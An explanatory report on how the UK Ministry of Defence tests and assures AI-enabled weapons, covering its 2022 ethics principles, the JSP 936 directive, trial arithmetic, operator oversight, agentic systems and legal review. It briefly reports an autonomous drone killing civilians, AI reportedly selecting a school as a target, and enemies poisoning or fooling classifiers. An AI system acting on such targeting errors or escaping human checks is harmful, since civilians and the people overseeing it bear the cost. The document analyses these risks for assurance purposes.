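# How the UK Ministry of Defence assures and tests AI-enabled weapons

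## What has the Ministry promised about AI in weapons?

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence, which runs Britain's armed forces and buys their equipment, published a strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) and a policy on using it responsibly. The policy covers everything from office software to missiles. In it, the Ministry promised that its AI would be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

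The word "demonstrably" means that a weapon meets the standard only if somebody can show that it works well. To do this, engineers gather evidence about a system and use it to argue how much confidence the system deserves, a process they call assurance. Much of the evidence comes from verification, which means checking a system against its written requirements, and validation, which means checking that it meets its users' needs. Suppose a drone's camera software is required to pick out nine in ten armoured vehicles in daylight. Software that does so would pass verification, but it could still fail validation if the unit using it expects to fight at dusk against an enemy who hides vehicles under netting.

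An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that directs one, in which AI helps find, identify, choose or engage targets. This includes systems that contain no explosive, such as software that sifts sensor data and proposes targets to an officer. A ship's defensive gun that detects an incoming missile and fires before any sailor could react also counts, if AI does the detecting. In a July 2026 answer, published in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), a minister said the Ministry was putting £1.8 billion towards a "Digital Targeting Web" and over £5 billion towards autonomous systems over four years.

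Autonomous weapon systems, at the far end of the spectrum, can select and engage targets with little or no human intervention. The UK has no agreed legal definition of them, but they already exist. A fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). These were reportedly the first documented deaths of that kind in the war.

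### Why learned software is harder to assure

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and a tester can usually trace a fault to the lines that caused it. With most current AI, developers instead collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the rule for recognising a tank, so nobody can inspect it. If the training pictures mostly showed tanks on open ground, the software may do badly in a forest, and reading the code won't reveal this. Individual outputs are also hard to predict or explain. A good test score may not hold in another place or season, or with another camera, and is even less likely to hold against an enemy who is trying to fool the software.

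The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the policy published with the strategy, acknowledges that some AI systems behave unpredictably in new or complex environments, and that the difficulty of interpreting how they reach decisions creates new problems for testing and certification. It adds that the challenge is broadly not new for a department used to dangerous work. That seems right about the organisation, which already has safety regulators and accident investigators, but less obviously right about the methods, since much of the older practice assumes that an engineer can work out how a system will behave from its design.

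When AI only advises, assurance has to cover the human user as well as the software. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made this point to the Ministry's ethics advisers, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). If such software mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard concluded that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong answer. An accuracy score for the software alone would not measure this.

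### The strategy and the policy

Of the two June 2022 documents, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is the plan for getting more AI into use. Its four objectives are to make the department "AI ready", to adopt AI at pace and scale, to strengthen the British defence AI industry, and to shape how the technology develops worldwide. It covers oversight briefly, stating that the right level of human control depends on the system, the mission and the context. It does, however, commit to human political control of nuclear weapons regardless of context. The defence minister Luke Pollard repeated that commitment in March 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

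The policy sets out how the Ministry should approach military AI. Ministers told Parliament, in a statement recorded in Hansard, that they were publishing it because the ethics of military AI was "a particularly important requirement". But the Ministry also wrote that it wanted to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, and compared the technology to electricity. People planning a large new system decide what they want, then manage the hazards of electricity through design, manufacture and use, without first debating whether electricity can be safe. The Ministry likewise declined to filter out weapon ideas at the early design stage, arguing that early limits would be arbitrary and would soon go out of date.

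That choice is sensible, because a ban drafted in 2022 around particular techniques would probably have become outdated. But it means the Ministry rules out few ideas at the start and relies almost entirely on later testing, legal review and approval to stop bad ones.

The policy's five ethical principles describe what those checks are supposed to protect. Human-centricity requires teams to assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout the system's life. These people include civilians, the Ministry's own staff and the targets of military action. Responsibility requires identified humans to answer for each part of a system and for its outcomes. Under this principle, a duty holder, the person who manages a risk to life, should not accept responsibility for a system unless satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the risk.

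The understanding principle requires the people who work with a system to know enough about its limits, including when not to use it. The Ministry conceded that some machine learning cannot be fully explained, so it settled for being able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy those formally accountable. The bias and harm mitigation principle requires teams to look for unintended harms and reduce them, for example by managing training data carefully and setting performance thresholds.

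The fifth principle, reliability, is that "AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure." The Ministry explained that systems must meet their design criteria and perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters", and that it must review and test those parameters regularly, especially when a system learns or moves to a new setting. Understandably, it gave no figure for what is acceptable, since a stock-control program and a missile could hardly share one. But nobody can use the principle to reject a weapon until someone has chosen the parameters.

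The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that helped to write the principles, published a stronger-sounding version on the day they came out. Its blog post, *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), added the word "safe" and a requirement to monitor, audit and evaluate regularly, but the Ministry's text is the authoritative one.

Each principle contains a "must", but the Ministry also described the principles as characteristics that its teams "will be expected to follow", and it attached no test, pass mark or penalty to them. The principles do not change existing legal duties. The Ministry set detailed requirements for testing and evidence more than two years later, in November 2024, in Part 1 of *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive based on the two documents of 2022.

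### What the Ministry allows in a weapon

The Ministry of Defence does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this might mean supervising the weapon in real time, or controlling it by setting its operating parameters beforehand.

Under the second form, a weapon could find and attack a target with nobody watching, once its parameters were set. The Ministry defended this by saying that, for example, a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles could be lost if a human had to approve each shot. It also argued that more autonomy does not necessarily make a weapon more capable, and named teams of humans and machines as its default approach.

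The Ministry ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. In an annex on lethal autonomous weapons, it stated that the UK has no fully autonomous weapon systems and does not intend to develop any. It opposed anyone having systems that work without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", and said that such weapons could not satisfy the law of armed conflict.

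This standard is usually called "meaningful human control", a phrase from the international debate on autonomous weapons. The policy does not use that phrase. The Ministry wrote of "involvement" when it stated what it opposes, and of "human control" when it explained that control need not happen in real time. The difference may matter less than it seems, because the Ministry decides case by case what counts as appropriate. It set no minimum, such as a limit on how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which weapons the policy rules out as "fully autonomous". The policy permits a weapon that fires unsupervised if the Ministry judges that setting its parameters was enough involvement.

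A case-by-case standard makes sense because a single rule for open sea with no civilian shipping and for a city street would be too strict at sea or too lax in the city. But the standard also makes human control depend on the weapon's reliability. A commander who sets limits and then lets the weapon act controls the outcome only so far as the weapon behaves predictably within those limits. Testing beforehand therefore has to prove more when there is less supervision during an attack.

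### Who drew up the principles

The Ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit drafted the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). The Ministry says the consultation took over 18 months and involved more than 100 experts, through interviews, workshops and trials of the principles on hypothetical uses of AI. CDEI officials said they had sought out critics of defence as well as insiders.

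In March 2021 the Ministry also convened an AI Ethics Advisory Panel. It had fifteen members when the policy came out, five of them from the Ministry or the armed forces. The rest came mainly from universities and industry, and one, Richard Moyes, came from the campaign group Article 36. The panel advises and scrutinises but cannot make decisions, and the Ministry does not count it as a formal board within its governance.

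The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) record members' comments on the draft principles at their first meeting. Moyes and another member found a principle called "Humanity" unclear and too close to existing law, and the Ministry rewrote it and renamed it "human-centricity". Members also noted that meaningful control was complex enough to deserve its own principle, separate from accountability, but the final text covers it under the principle of responsibility. Nick Colosimo of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems wanted the principles to state acceptable thresholds for how often something might go wrong and how serious the effect might be, weighed against military need, but the published principles mention thresholds without setting any.

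The panel had a smaller role in weapons policy than its membership might suggest. According to the policy, the panel did not help develop the Ministry's position on lethal autonomous weapons or its policy on AI safety. Its expertise informed the five principles, but not the annex that applies them to autonomous weapons.

Outsiders soon complained about the pace. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023), which draws on papers the campaign group obtained under freedom of information law, reports that the panel had helped with one of its three tasks, producing principles. The framework for applying them and the procedures for making decisions under them had still not appeared 14 months after the strategy. One panel member, Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, told a House of Lords committee that the panel had so far received drafts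 and given feedback, and that other bodies should have "a stick" to veto or review operations.

Some of this criticism is out of date. JSP 936 supplied a framework in 2024, and the Ministry now routinely publishes the minutes, though some older ones are partly redacted. The complaint about pace has held up better. Officials had planned quarterly meetings, which would have made about twenty by the end of 2025, but the panel held only its eleventh that December.

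### The unfinished refresh

According to the Ministry of Defence's record of that eleventh meeting, the head of the AI and Autonomy Unit told members that the 2022 approach needed refreshing because language models had changed the technology and a Strategic Defence Review had changed the department's plans. He presented the refresh as a chance to reaffirm the ethical principles and strengthen the policy around them.

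Members wanted the new text to cover cyber security and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out chains of steps towards a goal on their own. They also asked for ways to let a human operator disagree with the machine. They wanted "AI Assurance" and "Responsible AI" explained so that everyone would mean the same thing by them. They asked for these explanations a year after JSP 936, which suggests that the vocabulary had not yet settled.

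According to the minutes, members also called for more attention to the ethical risk of *not* using AI. The argument, already in the 2022 policy, is that if AI would make a strike more accurate or keep a soldier out of danger, refusing to use it also leads to deaths. This is fair, but it requires evidence that the system in question has these benefits, which gives the Ministry another reason to test. Members accompanied the call with a reminder about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a machine suggests.

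Six months later, the Ministry of Defence took a more urgent tone in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter dated 10 June. In it, the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and four senior colleagues promised "a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI". They also promised to develop the Ministry's legal and ethical framework, and to explore with the government's AI Security Institute ways to rapidly evaluate any model from any supplier.

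The government launched a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce at the same time. In its announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, it exempted the taskforce from "standard financial and procedural controls" but promised that the taskforce would work within strict assurance processes. Officials did not specify which procedures they meant, so it is unclear whether the exemptions apply to testing. They also promised an AI Expert Advisory Group that would build on the ethics panel.

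By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the new strategic approach, or of a policy to replace the one from 2022. The country had changed prime minister. In October an MP asked how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office's reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed work at the United Nations and with NATO but mentioned no new defence policy. The same month, Cole and Wilkinson urged the new government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing, and to be open about how it carries them out. Until the 2022 policy is replaced, the people building AI-enabled weapons for British forces work to its five principles and to JSP 936.

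## What must testing show before an AI-enabled weapon is used?

The Ministry of Defence turned its promise of demonstrable reliability into instructions for testing in Part 1 of JSP 936. In that document, "must" marks a requirement, and "should" marks good practice that teams ought to apply as far as they can. The same rules cover both a human-resources chatbot and a missile, though teams should apply them in proportion to the system's nature and maturity.

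Testing is especially important for AI-enabled weapons because older ways of checking software partly fail with AI. Engineers normally trace each requirement through the design to particular pieces of code, and back again. The Ministry accepts that with machine learning this is often impossible at the most detailed level. Since individual decisions may also be impossible to explain, it concludes that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". Testing therefore has to show how often the software is right, and in what conditions.

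### Reliable, robust and secure

The Ministry defines each term in its reliability principle separately. A reliable system behaves as intended within acceptable performance criteria, even if some individual outputs are unpredictable. A robust system responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design. Security covers accidental loss of data, attack by an adversary, and weaknesses that arise when the AI connects to other systems. The Ministry added resilience, meaning recovery from failure, and maintainability, meaning how easily engineers can fix and update the software.

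A hypothetical counter-drone classifier at an airbase shows how reliability, robustness and security differ. It labels each flying object in camera pictures "hostile drone" or "other", and a gun engages whatever it labels hostile. The classifier is reliable if it labels objects correctly often enough in ordinary conditions. It is robust if a hang-glider, which never appeared in its training pictures, produces a low-confidence warning and no shot. It is secure if an enemy can't tamper with the training pictures or paint a drone so that the classifier labels it "other". A classifier could be reliable without being robust or secure, and an accuracy score from an ordinary test day would not reveal this.

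### The tests, step by step

A team first defines the AI's operational design domain, which is the place, weather, sensors, targets and adversary action it was designed for. For the invented classifier, the domain might be one airbase in daylight and dry weather, with a particular camera and small drones within two kilometres. The Ministry of Defence warns that AI cannot be expected to be reliable outside its domain, and that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour inside it. Teams must therefore also limit what the system can do, for example by area, time or function, which makes the risk easier to measure. A gun is easier to test, for instance, if it can fire only over an empty field and not over a road.

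The main requirements after that fall into two groups.

| Stage | Compulsory ("must") | Advised ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Define the operating context and explain it to risk owners and operators | For digital systems, such as targeting software, identify the design domain |
| Performance | Set targets and demonstrate them with confidence that matches the risk of failure | State how testers will demonstrate each requirement |
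| Data | Produce separate training, test and verification data, and record where data came from | Collect verification data separately where possible |
| Inside the domain | Test across it, at its boundaries and on realistic edge cases | Give evidence that the testing was sufficient, such as coverage metrics |
| Outside the domain | Demonstrate safe behaviour | Include predictable enemy behaviour in risk analyses |
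| After an update | Test both existing and new behaviours | Plan in advance how to control a system that learns in use |
| In service | Monitor the environment and the AI's performance | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions |

The model learns from the training data. Developers use the test data to decide when it has learned enough, so a good score on that data may overstate its performance. A separate team then uses the verification data for an independent check. Keeping the three sets apart matters because a model can do well by memorising. If frames from one video of one drone end up in all three sets, the classifier will be tested on images very similar to those it learned from.

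The Ministry allows teams to split one dataset into three and advises them to check that each part resembles the original. That check would not catch a fault in the original. If the camera crew filmed every drone against a blue sky, all three parts will show only blue skies, and the classifier may have learned little about recognising drones against clouds. Verification data collected in a different place on a different day would be much better evidence, but the Ministry only recommends it.

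Teams must test realistic edge cases, such as a drone half hidden by a hangar at dusk. They are advised, but not required, to measure coverage, meaning how much of the domain the tests reached. This is arguably the most important recommendation, because without it a risk owner who reads that the system passed "across the domain" cannot tell whether it was tested at dusk twice or two hundred times.

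The Ministry asks that a weapon behave safely outside its domain. It accepts that teams probably can't identify every input in advance, but they must define and demonstrate a response to those they can reasonably expect. Teams also have to decide what counts as safe. If fog rolls in, the invented gun could stop firing, which protects friendly aircraft but leaves the base undefended, or it could keep operating with a less certain classifier. The Ministry calls these options "fail safe" and "fail operational" and tells teams to consider them carefully, without preferring either.

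When developers update a model, testers must repeat old tests as well as run new ones. This practice, called regression testing, guards against "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model learns new examples but performs worse on old ones. For example, the classifier might learn to spot a new fixed-wing drone and become worse at spotting quadcopters.

Monitoring continues once the system is in service, because conditions can change even if the software does not. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use as data, adversaries or circumstances change. The Ministry requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate" and lets each team decide what rate is appropriate.

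Robots and autonomous vehicles from the civilian market need extra tests. The team must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the makers designed for and the conditions of military use, and measure any drop in performance. For example, a commercial survey drone may navigate well by satellite over a building site, where nobody jams the signal, but an enemy may jam it in war. The Ministry must have as much confidence in AI from an outside supplier as in AI it develops itself.

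### The older safety standards

JSP 936 supplements existing safety rules. The Ministry of Defence names Defence Standard 00-055 as its primary standard for software, covering the safety of "programmable elements", the parts of a system that run on code. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for whole systems and defines "safe" as free from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm".

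For the invented weapon, 00-055 would cover the classifier, and 00-056 would cover the combination of classifier, camera, gun and crew. If engineers find that the AI creates a new hazard, they must report it to the people who manage the safety of the whole system. The engineers must also include the AI's own safety risks in the wider safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

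The only AI technique 00-055 addresses is machine learning, so the Ministry warns that teams using other techniques may need to develop further safety measures. The Ministry also requires teams to demonstrate compliance with the two standards "where appropriate", which leaves some room for judgement about when the standards apply.

### How much evidence is enough?

Confidence in a system must match the reliance that people place on it, and the risk owner, the person answerable for the risk, judges whether the evidence is adequate. The Ministry of Defence declined to provide a "dependability scale", which would have set out grades and the amount of evidence needed for each. Two risk owners could therefore reach different conclusions from the same test results for similar weapons without breaking a rule.

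Where AI replaces an existing method and the old performance targets are still acceptable, a team may argue that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent", or no worse overall. This comparison can hide differences in what each one misses. Suppose human spotters at the airbase miss one drone in twenty and the classifier misses one in twenty-five. The classifier is better overall, but if the spotters' misses are scattered while the classifier misses the same model of drone every time, an enemy could discover and exploit that weakness.

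The Ministry also points out that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, and that refusing to allow for this could waste much of what AI offers. Its one firm limit concerns "assurance risk", the danger that the assurance process itself will fall short, for example because requirements are vague or the system is too complex or keeps adapting. In some applications this risk will be too great, and then "AI must not be adopted". This is the closest the directive comes to a pass mark, but it sets no numerical threshold.

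The Ministry recognises that some AI may be unable to comply with all the compulsory requirements, and permits "tailoring" if the team assesses and manages the additional risk. Older systems that cannot meet the requirements go through the same process. A cover note adds that the directive in many ways represents an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that fall short are to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Together, these passages seem to let a system go ahead without meeting every "must", as long as somebody has assessed the gap. This flexibility is openly stated and probably unavoidable for a new directive, but it means that a requirement's existence is weak evidence that any particular weapon meets it.

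### A worked example

The Ministry sets no figures, but some arithmetic shows what a figure would demand. Suppose the risk owner for the invented classifier wants 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one hostile drone in a hundred. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of a correct answer in one trial would be 0.99, and the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The team needs enough trials to push that chance down to 5%, so that a classifier this bad would rarely produce a perfect run:

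0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To show a miss rate below 1%, the team needs 299 trials without a miss. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995, about ten times as many. If the team wants to allow for one miss, it needs 473 trials to support the 1% claim.

The trials must be independent. Three hundred frames from one flight of one drone are closer to one trial than to three hundred. The trials also measure only how often the classifier misses a drone. A separate set of trials is needed to show that it rarely mistakes a friendly aircraft for a drone.

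Suppose the airbase needs the classifier to work in ten conditions, including night, rain, fog and low sun. If the team spreads 300 trials evenly, each condition gets 30. Thirty trials without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 9.5%, so the classifier could miss one drone in eleven in fog and still detect every drone in the fog trials. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each condition takes 2,990 trials in total, and showing one below 0.1% takes 29,950.

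The zero-miss rule can also reject good systems. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the 1% target, has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. Its chance of doing so in all ten conditions is about 5%. In practice the team would have to allow some misses and run more trials.

If developers then retrain the model, the 2,990 trials no longer apply to the software in use. The team can easily rerun them with recorded footage, but repeating live flights may take months of work for every update. Footage also becomes weaker evidence with reuse, because each time developers study the errors and adjust the model, they fit it more closely to those recordings. A good score on them is then a less reliable guide to how the model will perform on drones it has never seen.

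The last problem is that an enemy can exploit a weakness the trials didn't reveal, and more trials don't solve it. The calculation assumes that the drones in the trials resemble the drones that will come. Suppose the classifier misses 40% of drones with a particular wing covering, and one trial drone in a thousand has it. There is a 74% chance that 299 trials include no such drone. An enemy who finds the weakness will put the covering on every drone, raising the miss rate to 40%, even though the original figure was correct for the trial drones. Testers can look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and the Ministry requires an analysis of reasonable threats. The findings are useful, but they don't provide a miss rate as random trials do.

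### Testing people and software together

So far, the gun has fired automatically on any aircraft the classifier labels hostile. If an officer decides whether to fire, the weapon's error rate also depends on how many of the classifier's mistakes the officer catches. Suppose the software labels five friendly aircraft in a hundred as hostile. An officer who catches four in five of these mistakes lets one through. With the same software, a tired officer who has eight seconds to decide and catches one in five lets four through.

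*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) contrasts such advisory systems with autonomous weapons, which attack a wrongly identified target unless something stops them. It adds that the danger in advisory systems may come from design choices as well as human mistakes. A screen that shows a confident label and hides the doubtful image encourages even a well-trained officer to agree. Blanchard later spoke about advisory systems to the Ministry's ethics panel.

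To test an advisory system properly, testers would need to have real operators use it under realistic pressure, include some wrong answers in its advice, and count how many the operators catch.

Some systems can also switch between advising and acting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage, and in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. Evidence from manual mode would include the operator's corrections, so it could not simply be applied to auto-fire mode.

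The Ministry of Defence covers part of this. Teams must involve users in developing and testing a system, and again after retraining. They must analyse how work is divided between people and AI in every mode and at every level of autonomy. Where people and AI learn from each other, teams must assure the behaviour of each pairing case by case. The Ministry also calls it essential that operators *train* on difficult cases that strain the partnership. But it does not specifically require anyone to measure how often operators catch the machine's errors, the number the invented example depends on.

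### Agents that change between tests

Agentic AI is even harder to test. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched "Agent Network", which uses agents to scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised "rigorous testing". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined how much confidence existing methods could justify for such systems. It reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions they rely on.

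Richard and colleagues concluded that agents weaken all eight assumptions. Three are about whether testers can specify the system: its possible behaviour has limits, testers can describe its inputs, and its connections to other systems stay fixed. Three are about stability: the system behaves repeatably, old evidence still applies, and its objective stays the same. The other two are that evidence about the parts applies to the whole system, and that people can supervise it.

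An agent chooses its own sources and tools while it runs, so in the field it may use a combination that testers have never seen. If it keeps a memory, the system also changes as that memory grows, even though nobody has updated it. Under JSP 936, an update triggers regression testing, but people may not recognise a change in memory as an update, so monitoring has to catch it.

They see the argument that connects evidence to claims as the weak point. Even if every test result is accurate and every form complete, the results may not justify a conclusion about behaviour in the field. Their review shows how a team could follow established practice and end up with less assurance than the paperwork suggests. Because it covers documented methods, it does not show that any particular agent is unsafe.

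They think developers could still make narrower claims if the methods mature. A team might define a tightly limited mission, judge the whole chain of steps as well as the final answer, build in limits that the software enforces as it runs, and measure how much behaviour varies between runs. Some evidence would have to come from use, so the decision to field the system would have to be reviewed continually, with conditions for when old evidence expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They did not assess whether people can supervise agents adequately, partly because that needs experiments with human operators.

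This is becoming a practical matter for Britain. In its June 2026 letter, the Ministry of Defence gave its new AI taskforce the job of automating parts of military planning and fielding swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems. The previous December, according to the ministry's minutes, members of its ethics panel had suggested that future doctrine look at how to track the many small actions that different AI systems inform, and how people checked them.

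### Has the Ministry updated the directive?

The Ministry of Defence committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years. The public version, V1.1, dates from November 2024, so a review was due by November 2026. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a revised version or a completed review, though the Ministry may have done one internally.

The Ministry had planned to develop Part 2, the accompanying guidance, during 2024. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a training website created with the Ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes it as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not currently available to the general public, but other pages on the site describe some of its contents. *How do you identify ethical risk?* mentions a five-question primer, a library of use cases and one-page method cards. The fifth question, given in *The UK's AI Principles*, is how a system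 might fail and what would follow, including the effects of misuse and of not using the system at all. These prompts are useful, but they don't specify how many trials a tester should run.

In early 2026, the Defence AI Centre, the Ministry's technical hub for AI, published more practical guidance in its *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, describes the handbook's step-by-step assurance process, checklists, and templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limitations. The legal and ethical part was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

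In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a review of the requirements in JSP 936. The review identified eight areas of practical difficulty, including whether evidence and argument are adequate. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they judged the directive a sound foundation but said that putting it into effect still requires better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations.

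## Who decides that the evidence is good enough, and does the system work in practice?

A risk owner judges the test evidence for an AI-enabled weapon, military lawyers advise on whether the weapon is lawful, and someone whose seniority depends on how serious the ethical risk appears must approve that risk. No single office in the Ministry of Defence certifies that the weapon is reliable. The Ministry has published most of the rules for this process and one report on how its organisations are applying them, but not its decisions on individual weapons.

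### From rating to approval

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires every project to start with an ethical risk assessment and to repeat it when a material change in scope or outputs could alter the risk. The assessment covers the five ethical principles and possible harms. It ends in one of five ratings, based on how severe and how likely the harm would be.

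| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, a top civil servant in the Ministry, or ministers "by exception" |
| Major | Defence-level bodies, such as the committees that oversee military requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision to its ordinary business processes |

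Even for the highest rating, an official usually gives approval, and an elected minister sees only the exceptions. However, a project can reach the top level of approval on ethical risk alone, even if it costs too little to qualify otherwise. This is useful for cheap drones, which might never go before an investment committee.

The Ministry gives "special attention" to AI in "kinetic effects" (roughly, physical force such as gunfire or explosives) and to novel or contentious uses. Teams must refer such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit where the ethical risk "warrants top-level departmental ownership" according to the risk table, so the policy does not guarantee senior review of every AI-enabled weapon. On the most natural reading, a missile project with a moderate ethical risk rating could stay within its own armed service. It is also unclear whether software that only proposes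 targets counts as a kinetic use. Internal rules may be stricter, but the public version of JSP 936 replaces references to many of them with a placeholder.

### The trouble with residual risk

The rating is based on residual risk, which the Ministry of Defence defines as the severity of a risk if the controls on it are "in place and working as intended". So the level of approval depends on a prediction that the controls will work.

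In its advisory form, the hypothetical airbase gun endangers one friendly aircraft in a hundred if an alert officer catches most of the software's mistakes, and four in a hundred if a tired one does not. If the lower risk is rated moderate and the higher one major, the team's estimate of the officer's alertness determines whether anybody outside the service has to approve the gun. A team that overestimates the officer's alertness would avoid the committee most likely to question that estimate, and no specific requirement makes the team measure the officer's performance first.

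Such safeguards seem to fail in war. Cole and Wilkinson write that a US strike on a school in Iran allegedly relied on out-of-date data. They add that AI reportedly selected the school and that the people supervising it missed the mistake. In a British assessment, that supervision would probably have counted as a control that lowered the rating.

There is still a decent case for using residual risk. Almost any weapon is dangerous before controls, so rating weapons on inherent risk would send nearly all of them to senior officials, who would have less time for each. Teams would also get no credit for making a weapon safer. A sensible compromise would be to accept a lower rating only once tests had shown that the controls work.

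The Ministry of Defence requires senior leaders to review ethical risks and keep evidence for their decisions, with advice from qualified staff. It recommends, but does not require, an independent ethics check for large projects, projects with significant ethical risk and teams that regularly produce AI. The same projects should have an ethics manager. This can be the existing safety or quality manager, if that person is competent and independent enough.

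The AI Ethics Advisory Panel has no power to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Its members seem to want more clarity about who does. According to the Ministry of Defence minutes of December 2025, they suggested case studies to show who, beyond the senior officers responsible for AI, makes decisions about it.

### The legal review

A weapon with an acceptable ethical rating may still be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Britain ratified in 1998, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so it covers weapons bought abroad as well as those designed at home.

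In Britain, lawyers from the three armed services have carried out these reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry's in-house think tank. They advise at a project's main milestones, before the weapon enters service. They ask whether any treaty bans or restricts the weapon, and whether by its nature it causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether forces can direct it at military targets and limit its effects, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The Ministry does not publish their advice.

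For an AI-enabled weapon, the question about military targets depends heavily on testing. Lawyers can look at an artillery shell's accuracy and blast radius, but for the airbase gun they would need to know how often it mistakes a light aircraft for a drone, in what weather, and whether anybody could stop it in time. The law sets no acceptable error rate, so a lawyer must judge whether the measured rate is good enough for the intended use. If testers have not measured the error rate in fog, the lawyer can only guess or forbid use in fog.

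The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires teams to seek legal advice at the start of a project and at relevant stages afterwards, and to tell the people concerned about any controls that keep the system within the law. Teams must also analyse how people and AI divide the work, partly to supply evidence for "legal reviews". JSP 936 does not name Article 36.

### Software that changes after the review

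POST, Parliament's science and technology office, notes that air defences that fire automatically have been in use for over 20 years and that Britain operates one, the Phalanx gun. Machine learning poses a different problem, because engineers can change what the software recognises within a day, after lawyers have finished reviewing the weapon.

British researchers have already shown how quickly AI models can be updated. The UK Government has described a trial on Salisbury Plain in which a joint UK-US team retrained algorithms for a swarm of British drones at a ground station and updated the model in flight. The UK Government's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes ANVIL, computer vision software from the Ministry's research laboratory, Dstl. ANVIL can be adapted to new targets and conditions within 24 hours when used with its ground station, and three Army units are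 receiving it so they can become familiar with it. The government presents ANVIL as a tool for search and reconnaissance, so it isn't an example of a weapon changing after legal review. But if similar software guided an armed drone, 24 hours would leave little time to repeat the tests, let alone the legal review.

An update that teaches the model to recognise a new kind of vehicle as a target probably needs a new legal review, because it changes what the weapon may attack, but a fix to a display bug probably doesn't. Lawyers could approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests that each must pass, and review the weapon again only when engineers want to make a change outside that range. JSP 936 provides some of what this approach would need. It requires teams to reassess ethical risk after material changes, and to have procedures for maintaining assurance when they expect to modify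 the AI. However, it has no rule for deciding when a retrained weapon legally counts as a new one.

### Suppliers and allies

A team that buys AI usually has less information than one that builds it, but must reach the same confidence. The Ministry of Defence warns that teams may have to set up their own extra assurance capabilities to make up for missing evidence. Suppliers must show that they are competent to deliver what is needed for the intended use. If they build on other people's software, including open-source code, they must make "compelling arguments" that it has not undermined confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented, partly in case an enemy has tampered with it.

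The wording is weaker on access after delivery, where contracts "should consider" access to the data and algorithms as well as the finished model. Without that access, a team may be unable to retrain the weapon or find out why it failed, so there is a good case for making this a "must".

Suppliers may also restrict how their products are used. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses a fictional case to show how these restrictions can clash with operational need when procurement moves fast. A commander could find that the software's licence forbids a mission even though lawyers have cleared the weapon.

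Allies may also have built their AI in ways that conflict with British policy. Before British forces use foreign AI or data, the Responsible AI Senior Officer of the organisation concerned must be satisfied that it meets the 2022 policy, and an ethics assurance statement must be provided. When Britain shares or exports its own AI, the requirement is weaker, and the officer "should" be satisfied, "as far as possible", that the partner will use it in line with that policy. This is understandable, because Britain can't control what an ally does with a system after handing it over.

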